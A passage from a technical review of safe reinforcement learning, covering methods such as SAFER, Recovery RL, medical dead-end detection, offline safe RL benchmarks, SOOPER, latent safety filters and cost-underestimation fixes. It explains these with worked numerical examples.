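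Slack and colleagues set the range to allow up to 15% unsafe actions in their experiments. They tested this limit and three others (0%, 30% and 45%) by choosing at random on new tasks, and report that the actual shares of unsafe actions matched the limits well. But an agent that is learning does not keep choosing at random. If the unsafe 15% of choices earned the most reward, it could learn to make only those. A much tighter range reduced violations on one task, but the arm also rarely succeeded.

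### The grasping experiment

The test tasks resemble the children's game Operation. A simulated robot arm must lift an object out of a box, and each step in which it touches the box counts as a violation. Slack and colleagues built 40 tasks with different objects and boxes and used six of the harder ones for evaluation. Each agent trained for 50,000 steps on each task. The table gives average success rates, with the average number of violations during training in brackets.

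| Task | SAC, from scratch | PARROT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% (2,045) | 0.0% (6,332) | 21.0% (610) |
| 2 | 0.0% (876) | 12.8% (307) | 87.4% (51) |
| 3 | 0.0% (1,055) | 25.7% (13) | 89.3% (10) |
| 4 | 0.0% (2,736) | 16.1% (541) | 28.1% (455) |
| 5 | 0.0% (2,188) | 33.9% (2,414) | 54.4% (1,707) |
| 6 | 2.3% (756) | 6.3% (932) | 83.3% (7) |

SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on every task. Its success rate was above 80% on tasks 2, 3 and 6. On task 6 it succeeded 83.3% of the time and had 7 violations, compared with 2.3% and 756 for learning from scratch. It failed more than 70% of the time on tasks 1 and 4. On task 5 it touched the box on about one step in 29.

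PARROT averaged more violations than learning from scratch on tasks 1, 5 and 6. Its results varied widely between runs, and on tasks 5 and 6 the difference is well within that variation. SAFER's advantage over PARROT in violations is similarly uncertain on tasks 3 and 4.

A better test of whether recorded failures help is to compare SAFER with a version of PARROT that had the safety variable but trained only on safe, successful recordings. That version averaged about 13% success over the six tasks, compared with 61% for SAFER, and had about 18,500 violations in total, compared with 2,840. The safety variable also mattered, since SAFER's success rate without it never exceeded 10% on either of the two tasks where Slack and colleagues tried removing it.

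### What the recordings cost

The 50,000 steps per task exclude the 1,000,000 recorded steps that SAFER first learned from, which is more than three times as many as it took on all six test tasks together. It is unclear from the paper whether 1,000,000 is the total or the number for each of the 40 tasks in the recorded data. If it is per task, SAFER learned from 40 million recorded steps.

Every recorded step also needed a safety label and a label for whether it belonged to a successful episode. The simulator could supply both, but a person who spent one second on each safety label would need about 278 hours to label a million steps.

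The recordings also had to include failures. If 1% of a million recorded steps were unsafe, the recordings would contain 10,000 violations. SAFER avoided about 1,140 violations per test task compared with learning from scratch, so it would have to learn about nine new tasks to prevent as many violations as the recordings contained. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on real equipment, this kind of skill learning makes sense mainly when the failures have already happened or when one set of recordings will serve many tasks.

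Slack and colleagues advise against running an unsafe policy in the real world to collect failures. They recommend the method where failure data already exists or a simulator can produce it. This excludes some of the most dangerous applications, because the worst accidents are rare and many never appear in the records.

### Learning when to back away

A robot can also collect its failures deliberately, under supervision and at low speed. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used such recordings to estimate the risk of each action. Let c be 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. The risk is

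Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to distant violations. One policy tries to complete the task. If the risk of its proposed action exceeds a threshold, a second policy, trained only to reduce risk, acts instead.

On one navigation task, γ was 0.8 and the risk threshold was 0.3. If a collision is certain in n steps, the risk is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.33 at five steps and 0.26 at six, so the recovery policy takes control five steps before the collision. If the chance of a collision is only one half, it takes control two steps before.

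When the recovery policy replaces an action the task policy proposed, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy as if its proposed action had caused the outcome. The task policy then learns that dangerous proposals lead back to safety and earn little reward. Without this step, the agent rarely completed its task.

To collect failures, the researchers steered simulated robots into the nearest obstacle or towards blocks that were easy to topple. For a task of extracting one block from among others, they recorded 20,000 steps, including 363 violations. Performance was still good with only 1,000 steps, which would include about 18 violations if the proportion stayed the same. Performance fell sharply when they removed the preliminary training on these recordings, but much less when they kept it and stopped updating the risk estimate and recovery policy during the task.

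Recovery RL was also tested on a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The score was the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method on the robot, and 2 to 20 times as high in simulation. However, the score leaves out the 649 violations in the robot's recordings, which people caused on purpose. These were easy to collect safely because the obstacles were 3D-printed and the contact was controlled, but nobody could collect that many examples of a surgical robot cutting an artery.

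The causes of the remaining violations differed by task. On the block-extraction task, more than 95% occurred while the recovery policy was in control, so the agent had detected the danger but failed to escape it. On the surgical robot, none of the violations occurred under the recovery policy, so the risk estimate had missed the danger every time.

### Finding treatments to avoid

Hospitals already have records of failures, because some patients die. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died, to look for treatments that tend to lead to a dead-end, a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. It does not try to find the best treatment, which would require evidence about options that doctors rarely choose.

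Let D(s, a) be the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s, assuming the best possible treatment from then on. Suppose a treatment leads to a critical state 30% of the time, where even the best care leaves a 90% chance of death, and otherwise to a stable state where that chance is 10%. Then

D = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Fatemi and colleagues propose that a policy choose a treatment with probability at most 1 − D, which here is 66%. If a treatment makes death certain, the policy may never choose it. They prove that this rule limits each treatment in proportion to its danger if the values of D are correct.

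In practice, neural networks use records to estimate D and the chance of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues set the threshold for a red flag at an estimated D of 25%. This threshold best separated survivors from non-survivors in their data, but it is far below the certainty that defines a dead-end. Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it classified 2.7% of those patients as already in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

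Survivors greatly outnumber the patients who die, so even these low false-positive rates can make a large share of the flags wrong. If the 48-hour rates applied to everyone in the test group, the method would flag about 8 of the 282 patients who died and about 5 of the 2,660 who survived. A survivor cannot have been in a dead-end, so roughly two in five flags would be wrong. Fatemi and colleagues therefore warn against using the flags alone to withhold treatment.

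The records also cannot show that the flagged treatments caused the deaths, because of the same confounding that affected the AI Clinician. A record could end in "death" because doctors had disconnected life support or the patient had asked to stop treatment, so the networks may have learned partly to predict when people would give up on treatment. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its warnings.

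### Learning a whole policy from records

SAFER and Recovery RL still learn each new task by acting. Offline safe reinforcement learning instead tries to learn a complete policy from recorded data alone, maximising reward within a cost budget. This removes the risk during training, but the agent also loses the chance to find out that an estimate is wrong.

Suppose the safety budget allows a total cost of 2, and an agent is considering 25 actions that are missing from the recorded data, each of which would lead to a total cost of 3. If its cost estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the 25 estimates will be about 1 on average. The agent would therefore tend to choose an action that looks well within budget but actually exceeds it. Trying the action would soon reveal the mistake, but an offline agent has only the recorded data. Offline methods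 therefore usually keep the policy close to recorded behaviour or assume the worst about unfamiliar actions, though too much of either makes the policy overcautious.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the field's standard benchmark. It contains over 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks in robot control and driving. The recordings come from agents trained in the simulators under various limits on safety violations, so exploration had taken place before the offline learning began.

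The table shows average results from 2023 for four methods on a selection of the tasks. The first number in each cell is reward, scaled so that 0 is the lowest reward on record for the task and 1 is the highest. The second is cost divided by the budget, so any value above 1 is a violation.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (robots) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (robots) | MetaDrive (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
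| Copy all recordings | 0.34, 2.30 | 0.57, 3.35 | 0.49, 2.09 |
| Copy only safe recordings | 0.27, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.84 | 0.20, 1.20 |
| CPQ | 0.36, 3.15 | 0.17, 1.03 | −0.06, 0.05 |
| CDT | 0.48, 1.01 | 0.66, 1.08 | 0.34, 0.59 |

Copying only safe episodes greatly reduced cost but also reduced reward, and the resulting policy was not always safe. On one driving task, its cost was 3.25 times the limit, although every episode it copied had stayed within that limit.

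CPQ estimates the future reward and cost of each action and penalises actions that appear too costly. On one robot task its cost was 12.5 times the budget, while in driving it incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute these swings to errors in the cost estimates. A small error can determine whether an action seems to be within the budget, whereas in ordinary offline learning it may change little. CDT avoids some of this problem by predicting which action would come next in an episode with a given total reward and cost. It had the best balance of the four, though its average cost was slightly over budget on both groups of robot tasks.

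More recordings reduced cost for most methods, but mislabelled recordings increased it for some. When Liu and colleagues marked some high-cost episodes as low-cost and raised their rewards, CPQ's reward fell sharply on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and its cost rose. A failure labelled as a success can thus do more harm than one left out of the data, because the learner treats it as an example to follow.

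### What the latest benchmark results mean

Newer methods do much better. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (March 2026) reported safe policies on all 38 tasks and better results than every competing method on 16 of them. *DexDICE* (November 2026) met the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks and was the best safe method on 19. It used a revised version of the recordings, so the two papers' totals are not directly comparable.

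DexDICE learns from 10 high-reward episodes, 10 safe ones and the full set of recordings. It looks for a high-reward policy within the range of behaviour that the safe episodes cover, without copying how often each behaviour occurs in them. In the tests, this earned more reward than matching the safe episodes closely, which tended to reproduce their mediocre performance.

In these results, a "safe" policy is one whose average cost per episode stays within a limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that the benchmark does not require safety in every state. That study tested three trained policies per method for 20 episodes each. If accidents happen in 1 episode in 100, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 episodes will include one.

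Averaging over budgets can also hide violations. Liu and colleagues tested each method with three budgets and averaged the results. A method whose costs were 1.6, 0.7 and 0.5 times the three budgets would average 0.93 and count as safe, despite exceeding the first budget by 60%.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) formally guarantees a limit on how much unsafe data is in the training set, but the guarantee does not cover the behaviour of the resulting policy. The study generated its safety labels from the benchmark's cost functions, so it did not test how the method performs when people make labelling mistakes.

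Researchers could measure how safe all these policies were because they ran them in a simulator after training. Without a reliable simulator of its patients, a hospital that learned a treatment policy from its records would also have to estimate the policy's safety from records, and would face the difficulties that arose in the AI Clinician dispute.

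## Can a learned model or a simulator take the risk instead?

An agent can also make its mistakes in a model of the world, where a collision harms nobody. In model-based learning, the agent uses its recorded steps to fit a predictor of what happens next,

s′ ≈ f(s, a),

where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. It then tries out sequences of actions inside the predictor and acts in the world only on plans whose predicted cost is within the budget. The predictor can produce any number of imagined steps, so the agent needs fewer real ones. Engineers can also write the predictor themselves from the laws of physics, which makes it a simulator. In both cases, a plan is only as safe as the predictions behind it.

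### How errors grow along a plan

Errors build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a model misplaces a car by 1 cm at every step, and any error already present grows by 10% per step, because a car that is slightly off course also turns at slightly the wrong moment. After n steps, the error in centimetres is

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹ = (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1.

The error is 16 cm after 10 steps, 98 cm after 25 and nearly 12 metres after 50. If a plan clears a parked van by half a metre, the agent can rely on it for only 18 steps.

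Short imagined runs limit the problem. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) started each run from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps. An agent can also replan after every real step, but each plan still has to extend far enough ahead to show a danger while there is time to avoid it.

### A margin that shrinks with data

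A cautious agent adds a margin to each predicted cost to allow for prediction errors. Suppose a plan has a predicted cost of 0.06 with an uncertainty of 0.03, and the budget is 0.10. If the margin is twice the uncertainty, the total is 0.06 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.12, so the agent rejects the plan. If more data halve the uncertainty and leave the prediction unchanged, the total falls to 0.09 and the plan passes. More data can therefore let the agent try more plans under the same budget. However, halving the uncertainty usually takes about four times as much data, and the agent has to collect it using plans that already pass.

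The margin protects only if the uncertainty estimate is right. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. But networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, and then their predictions agree and the uncertainty estimate is too low.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

SafeDreamer (2024) combined safe reinforcement learning with a learned world model. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as safe only after learning has converged. Two 2026 methods from ETH Zurich aim to keep the expected cost within the budget in every training episode.

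*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe baseline policy, called the prior policy, which may come from a simulator or offline data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, checks every action that the learning policy proposes. It adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and then follows the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy acts. The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty for every step at which the model is uncertain.

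Suppose the cost budget is 5 and the agent has accumulated a cost of 3. The model predicts 1.2 more, and the penalty for uncertainty adds 1. The total of 5.2 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. Once data have reduced the penalty to 0.5, the total is 4.7 and the agent may take the same action.

The learning policy trains inside the model, where it can take risks without causing real harm. An episode in the model ends when the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid these takeovers when it can earn more reward by itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent continued to incur high safety costs on two tasks.

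They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode, and that the average reward lost per episode shrinks as training continues. The proof makes several assumptions:

- the prior policy is safe under every model that the initial knowledge allows;
- the environment responds smoothly to actions, within known limits;
- the true behaviour of the environment always lies inside the model's uncertainty range.

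The experiments used ensembles of neural networks, which do not ensure the third condition. The budget also limits only the average, and Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular dangerous states to future work.

In simulation, SOOPER started from prior policies trained with slightly wrong physics and continued learning with the correct physics. Its measured average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. SOOPER was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a simulator-trained prior policy, the car roughly doubled its reward over five training runs and kept to its budget throughout. It also improved safely from a prior policy learned from 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps a second.

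A prior policy also saves interactions. On one simulated navigation task with a small target, agents that learned from scratch failed to solve the task in 200 episodes. SOOPER succeeded by starting from a policy trained on a larger target. Another agent started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its fallback. It was also safe, but it learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### Testing a plan in many possible worlds

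Vignola and colleagues replace the penalty for uncertainty with a set of complete models, each a possible version of the environment. A plan has to stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. Suppose the reduced budget is 0.10 and five models predict costs of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.11 for the same plan. The average is 0.074, but the fifth prediction exceeds the budget, so the agent rejects the plan. It may accept the plan later if new data lower the fifth model's prediction.

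The guarantee requires at least one model to be close to the truth. If each randomly drawn model is close with probability q, then all M of them miss with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. To keep this below δ, the agent needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q).

With q = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 299 models. But q falls quickly as the number of values describing the state grows. If a model has a 0.1 chance of being close on each value, it has a 0.01 chance of being close on two and a 1 in 10 million chance of being close on all seven that describe the race car. The agent would need about 30 million models for the car. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their small simulated tasks and five neural networks on the car. They say the guarantee does not apply to the neural version.

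When exploring, their agent must also choose plans that pass through enough uncertain states to teach it something, and it stops exploring when no safe plan meets this requirement. They prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, and that the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe changes. The agent can't reach a better policy if getting there requires passing through unsafe ones, and the methods that expand a safe set have the same limitation.

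In two simulated balancing tasks, the agent stayed within its budget in every episode, while a version that checked plans only against the average model broke the constraint in both. On the race car, the agent first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving and then practised for 75 episodes. In three such runs, it improved on the starting policy and its average cost stayed within the budget. The average-model version had higher costs.

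Cost here meant the energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. The three runs had 225 episodes in total. Even if no episode had included a hard collision, the 3 / F rule would show only that hard collisions happen in fewer than about 1 in 75 episodes, and that bound would apply only if the policy had never changed.

### Practising on related tasks

In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) let the agent break the constraint freely in simulated training tasks but not in the real task that follows. The tasks all belong to one family. For example, a robot hand might handle surfaces with different amounts of friction. In this approach, called constrained meta-learning, the agent uses its experience of many tasks to learn a new one quickly and safely.

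During training, the algorithm selects representative tasks so that nearly every task in the family is close to one of them. It learns a good policy for each, plus a single policy that is safe in all of them. On the real task, the agent begins with the safe policy. It then picks the task-specific policy with the highest predicted reward. Like Zuo and Stradi's agents, it at first uses the new policy in only a small, random share of episodes.

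The agent compares the rewards and costs it measures with those predicted in training. If they differ by more than chance and the known prediction error can explain, it drops the candidate and tries the next. Otherwise, it increases its use of the candidate in stages until it uses it almost all the time.

The number of real interactions required is about

C / (ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵),

where C is the number of representative tasks, ξ is the safe policy's margin, ε is the acceptable loss of reward and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Ni and Kamgarpour proved that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Without the training phase, the best earlier bound for a method that learns a model has S²A in place of C and a further factor of 1/(1 − γ). With 1,000 states and 4 actions, S²A is 4 million, so training saves a great deal if a few hundred tasks can represent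 the family.

It saves much less if the tasks differ in many ways. Halving the spacing between representative tasks doubles their number if the tasks differ in one physical quantity, but multiplies it by 32 if they differ in five.

The only experiment used a 7-by-7 grid where tasks differed in how often the agent moved in a random direction. All four methods compared were safe on the 10 test tasks, and this method lost about half as much reward as the best of the other three. It requires a policy that is safe in every task, which may be the hardest requirement to meet outside a grid. Staying parked comes close to such a policy in driving, but there may be none in medicine, where withholding treatment can also cause deaths.

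### Learning to drive among copies

A driving agent can get far more practice in a simulator than on a road. In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars in a scene and learn from their interactions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes scenes with up to 64 cars, so one simulated second can provide 64 seconds of driving experience. *SPACeR* (2025) cites GIGAFlow, a 2025 system, as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies.

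According to the 64-car paper, the best reinforcement learning agents of the time were far less reliable than human drivers, who crash as often as once every 24,800 km in San Francisco. Testing a fixed policy against the American rate of reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles of driving, which 64 simulated cars could cover at 25 miles per hour in about 1,000 hours of simulated time. But the result would apply only to simulated traffic.

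Simulated traffic can differ from real traffic because it has no human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play, in which a policy trains with copies of itself, can produce driving conventions that work but are "alien" to people. For example, the copies might all learn that the faster car goes first at a junction, which would work among themselves but not with a human driver who expects to have right of way.

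Cornelisse and colleagues therefore reward the agent for reaching its goal safely and train it to stay close to the behaviour in 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Comparable imitation-learning methods use about 1,250 hours, or 2,500 times as much. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the policies coordinated with recorded human drivers who were not in the training data. But a recorded driver cannot brake or swerve in response, so this test doesn't show how people would react to the car. *SPACeR* instead uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) uses no demonstrations and generates its driving scenes procedurally.

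The race car is better evidence that a policy can move safely from a simulator to the real world, because the policy trained in simulation stayed within its budget on the physical car. But the car drove alone, in an enclosed area with three fixed obstacles.

### Hazards missing from the simulator

A simulator contains only the hazards somebody modelled. If its roads never flood, an agent can drive any number of simulated miles without learning to stop for water. The agent will also seem safe in floods, because the simulation will have recorded no flood accidents.

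Designers can reduce the gap by randomly varying the simulator's physics during training. A simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres if it always brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the braking rate varies between 5 and 9, the stopping distance varies between 22 and 40 metres, so a policy must leave at least 40 metres to be safe every time. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies with SPiDR, a 2025 method that adds a safety margin to this variation. It adds a penalty to an action when the varied simulators predict different outcomes, so the agent avoids manoeuvres whose outcome depends on physics that nobody has measured precisely.

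If engineers can bound how much reality can differ from the simulator at each step, they can require a policy that is safe in every environment within that bound. If the bound is too loose, no useful policy will meet this requirement.

These precautions work best when the simulator includes the right quantities with slightly wrong values. A braking range of 5 to 9 may cover a wet road, but on ice the rate might be 1, and the car would need 200 metres to stop. Varying the braking rate also won't add a flood or a school bus to the simulator. A cautious policy can still cope with some surprises. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The prior policies had been trained without such disturbances, yet SOOPER stayed within its budget on every task.

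### Seeing a spill coming

Some failures, such as sweets spilling out of an open bag, are extremely hard to simulate with equations but easy to recognise in a photograph. Nakamura and colleagues used human judgements of such failures to build a latent safety filter. Their world model compresses camera images into a long list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z changes with each action. People label recorded images as showing a spill or not, and a classifier ℓ learns from these labels to give spills a negative score and other states a positive one.

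The filter also has to recognise states where a spill has become inevitable. It does so by calculating

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after action a. V is the lowest score ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose the robot has just jerked up the closed end of the bag. Nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ is 0.8, but even the best next action leads to a state where V is −0.2. V is then already −0.2. Before each action, the filter predicts the V that will follow. If this is 0.3 or less, a safety policy takes over.

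In a simulated example with blocks, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The table shows the results of 50 attempts per method to lift one block from between two others. The risk-threshold method estimates the chance of a future violation, much as Recovery RL does.

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Neither |
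|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk threshold of 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk threshold of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the real robot, the researchers recorded 1,000 attempts with random actions, 150 successful lifts of the bag and 150 spills. The filter then learned inside the world model, with no further real spills. When tested on a policy that had learned a bad way to lift the bag, the filter reduced the number of attempts with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a fall from 11 to 4 out of 15. Only one of the remaining spills lost more than 5% of the sweets, while the unfiltered policy often lost about 85%. With a good policy, the robot dropped one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without the filter.

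A spill rate of about one in four is still far too high for boiling water. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change the constraint while the robot is in use by giving it an image of what to avoid, but the robot still needs a world model that predicts the outcome correctly.

### When the world model is wrong

Gaps in the data can make a filter too cautious or not cautious enough. Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a car on data with no right turns, and the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. The opposite error is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that a world model can "hallucinate" a harmless outcome in a situation it has no data on. Its method, UNISafe, therefore treats a state as unsafe when the predictions an ensemble of networks makes about it differ too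 much.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, give an example where this fails. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that increased the car's speed by half. The networks had all learned the original speed, so their predictions still agreed until the car hit an obstacle.

Their own filter compares each prediction with the latent state that the robot infers from its next camera image. When recent errors are larger, the filter searches more widely around the predicted state for the lowest value of V. Suppose V is 0.4 at the predicted state, and the safety policy takes over if the lowest value found is 0.15 or below. A narrow search might find a minimum of 0.35, so the robot continues. After several large errors, a wider search might find 0.1, so the safety policy takes over.

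Cao and Bansal tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded attempts that had failed and counted how many each filter rescued. When the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, their filter rescued twice as many as the best earlier filter. In a simulated task with similar faults, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stopped the robot from finishing.

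Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the search distance, not on how often the robot fails. Their filter searches widely while it has little data, then narrows the search if the predictions prove accurate. After that, it becomes more cautious only once a prediction has gone wrong. If a car has driven for an hour on dry road and meets ice in the middle of a bend, the first large error may come too late for the filter to prevent a crash.

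## When does learning from fewer interactions make an agent less safe?

An agent that learns from half as many interactions commits more violations in total if its violation rate more than doubles. PARROT's extra violations on some grasping tasks may be an example. A more general cause of extra violations is the way many data-efficient agents estimate cost.

These agents use off-policy learning, which means that they learn about their current policy from experience that other policies produced, including their own earlier versions. They store each step in a replay buffer, recording the state s, the action a, the cost c and the next state s′. The record stays useful after the policy changes, because it shows how the environment responded. From these records, a neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total cost that will follow an action, by moving each estimate towards

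c + γ Q(s′, a′).

Here a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′, and γ gives slightly less weight to later costs. A second network estimates future reward in the same way. If the agent makes one update per interaction and each update uses 256 stored steps, it uses each step about 256 times on average. An on-policy method such as PPO uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it.

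The drawback is that the agent may never have tried a′ in s′, so the network has to guess its cost.

### How an agent selects its own underestimates

An agent that learns by acting can favour actions whose cost it underestimates, just as an offline agent does. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and an agent can choose among ten actions, each with a true cost of 0.2. Its cost estimates are correct on average, but they have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. There is an 82% chance that at least one estimate is below 0.1, and the lowest will be about 0.05 on average. If the agent chooses the action with the lowest estimate, the estimated cost will on average be about half the budget, while the true cost is twice the budget. This bias comes entirely from choosing the lowest estimate. With 100 actions, the lowest estimate would average −0.05, although a real cost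 can't be negative.

The error also spreads to earlier steps, because each estimate is used as a target for the one before it. If every later step adds an underestimate of 0.15 and γ is 0.9, the total underestimate can reach 0.15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1.35.

Unlike an offline agent, this agent can discover its mistake by violating the constraint, but a large replay buffer can delay its learning from the violation. If the buffer holds a million steps and each update draws 256 at random, the agent first learns from a new violation after about 3,900 updates on average.

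In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out that even a small error in the cost estimate can push the Lagrange multiplier in the wrong direction. If the budget is 25, the true cost is 27 and the estimate is 23, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

They measured the bias in a Lagrangian version of SAC by comparing its cost estimates with the average cost of 100 test episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the agent often exceeded its budget. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also reports consistent underestimates in constrained policy optimization and the Lagrangian method with a damped multiplier, which are both on-policy. So reusing old data can make the bias worse, but it is not the only cause.

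A learned constraint can fail in the same way, and the failure is harder to detect. If the ten estimates come from a cost function trained on people's labels, the agent will again favour the action whose cost is most underestimated. When the programmer supplies the true cost function, trying the action reveals its cost of 0.2, but a learned function's estimate will stay at 0.05, however often the agent tries the action, until somebody labels the new behaviour.

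### Raising the estimates

Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, adds a margin for uncertainty to each cost estimate, much as cautious model-based agents do. It trains an ensemble of cost networks and combines their estimates as

average + k × standard deviation,

where k sets the size of the margin. If k is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the lowest estimate in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and the agent correctly rejects all ten actions. CAL also strengthens the penalty as cost rises above the budget and relaxes it when cost is below, which reduces swings during training. Without the margin (k = 0), the agent had significantly more violations and never found a policy within the budget on two navigation tasks.

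Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy that changed only once a week bid for 47,244 advertisers. A violation meant missing an advertiser's target return. In the fourth week, CAL's violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice as much in payments as the best of them. That violation rate may be tolerable in advertising, but it would be unacceptable if each violation injured someone.

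Gao and colleagues raise the estimates only near known dangers. Their method, MICE, remembers recent states where the agent incurred a cost. It compares each new state with the ten most similar states in memory and adds an extra cost of

√(Σ 0.001 / (l² + 0.001)),

where l is the distance to each remembered state. If all ten distances are zero, the extra cost is √10, or about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 only 0.1. MICE then rescales this number and reduces its weight as training continues, so that the final estimates can approach the true costs.

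In tests on eight simulated tasks, MICE greatly reduced violations during training and earned about as much reward as the alternatives or more. Adding the same constant to every cost estimate worked less well. It reduced reward, and raising the constant from 3 to 5 increased violations. However, Gao and colleagues trained for 10 million steps per run, so MICE made learning safer but not especially fast. MICE also needs an accurate cost function, because it can store a danger in memory only if that function marks it.

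### Limiting exploration by predicted cost

Better estimates do not make an agent's deliberate exploration safe. Some off-policy agents shift their actions towards those with the highest plausible reward, which helps them find good policies sooner but can lead them into danger. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that limits this shift.

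If the predicted cost is within the budget, COX-Q shifts the action towards higher reward. If it is over the budget, COX-Q looks for a direction that does not reduce the estimated reward or increase the estimated cost. It then limits the size of the shift. For example, if the budget is 10, the predicted cost is 8, and each unit of shift adds 4 to the cost, the largest shift allowed is (10 − 8) / 4 = 0.5. If the predicted cost were 11 and the shift would raise it, COX-Q would not shift the action at all. In most of the experiments, COX-Q also reduced the maximum shift when recent costs were over the budget.

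COX-Q corrects its cost estimates by using five networks that each predict a range of possible total costs instead of a single average. It pools the predictions and can discard the lowest. For example, if the pooled predictions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, their average is 4, but discarding the lowest two raises it to 6.3. Li and colleagues discarded low predictions only in the tasks with speed limits. In navigation, where costs are rare, they found that discarding predictions could slow learning, so they used a cautious estimate based on the higher-cost half of the predicted outcomes.

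On four speed-limit tasks, COX-Q learned from fewer interactions than the on-policy methods and kept its training cost near or below the budget, especially in the middle and late stages. On five navigation tasks, it earned at least as much reward as other off-policy methods. The on-policy methods stayed within the budget on these tasks but earned much less reward.

COX-Q exceeded the cost budget early in navigation training because its networks underestimated cost. Its exploration rule made little difference on these tasks, where pursuing higher reward rarely conflicted with reducing cost. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the exploration method. COX-Q's limit on exploration depends on accurate cost estimates, which an agent is least likely to have at the start of training.

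### When caution slows learning

Overestimating cost causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example, a car can take a fast street with an expected cost of 0.3 or a slow one with a cost of 0.1. Its budget is 0.2, so it should split its trips evenly, for a reward of 8. The table shows what happens if it misjudges the fast street's cost by 0.1 in either direction.

| Estimated cost of fast street | Share of trips on fast street | True average cost | Reward |
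|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (too low) | all | 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.3 (correct) | one half | 0.20 | 8 |
| 0.4 (too high) | one third | 0.17 | 7.3 |

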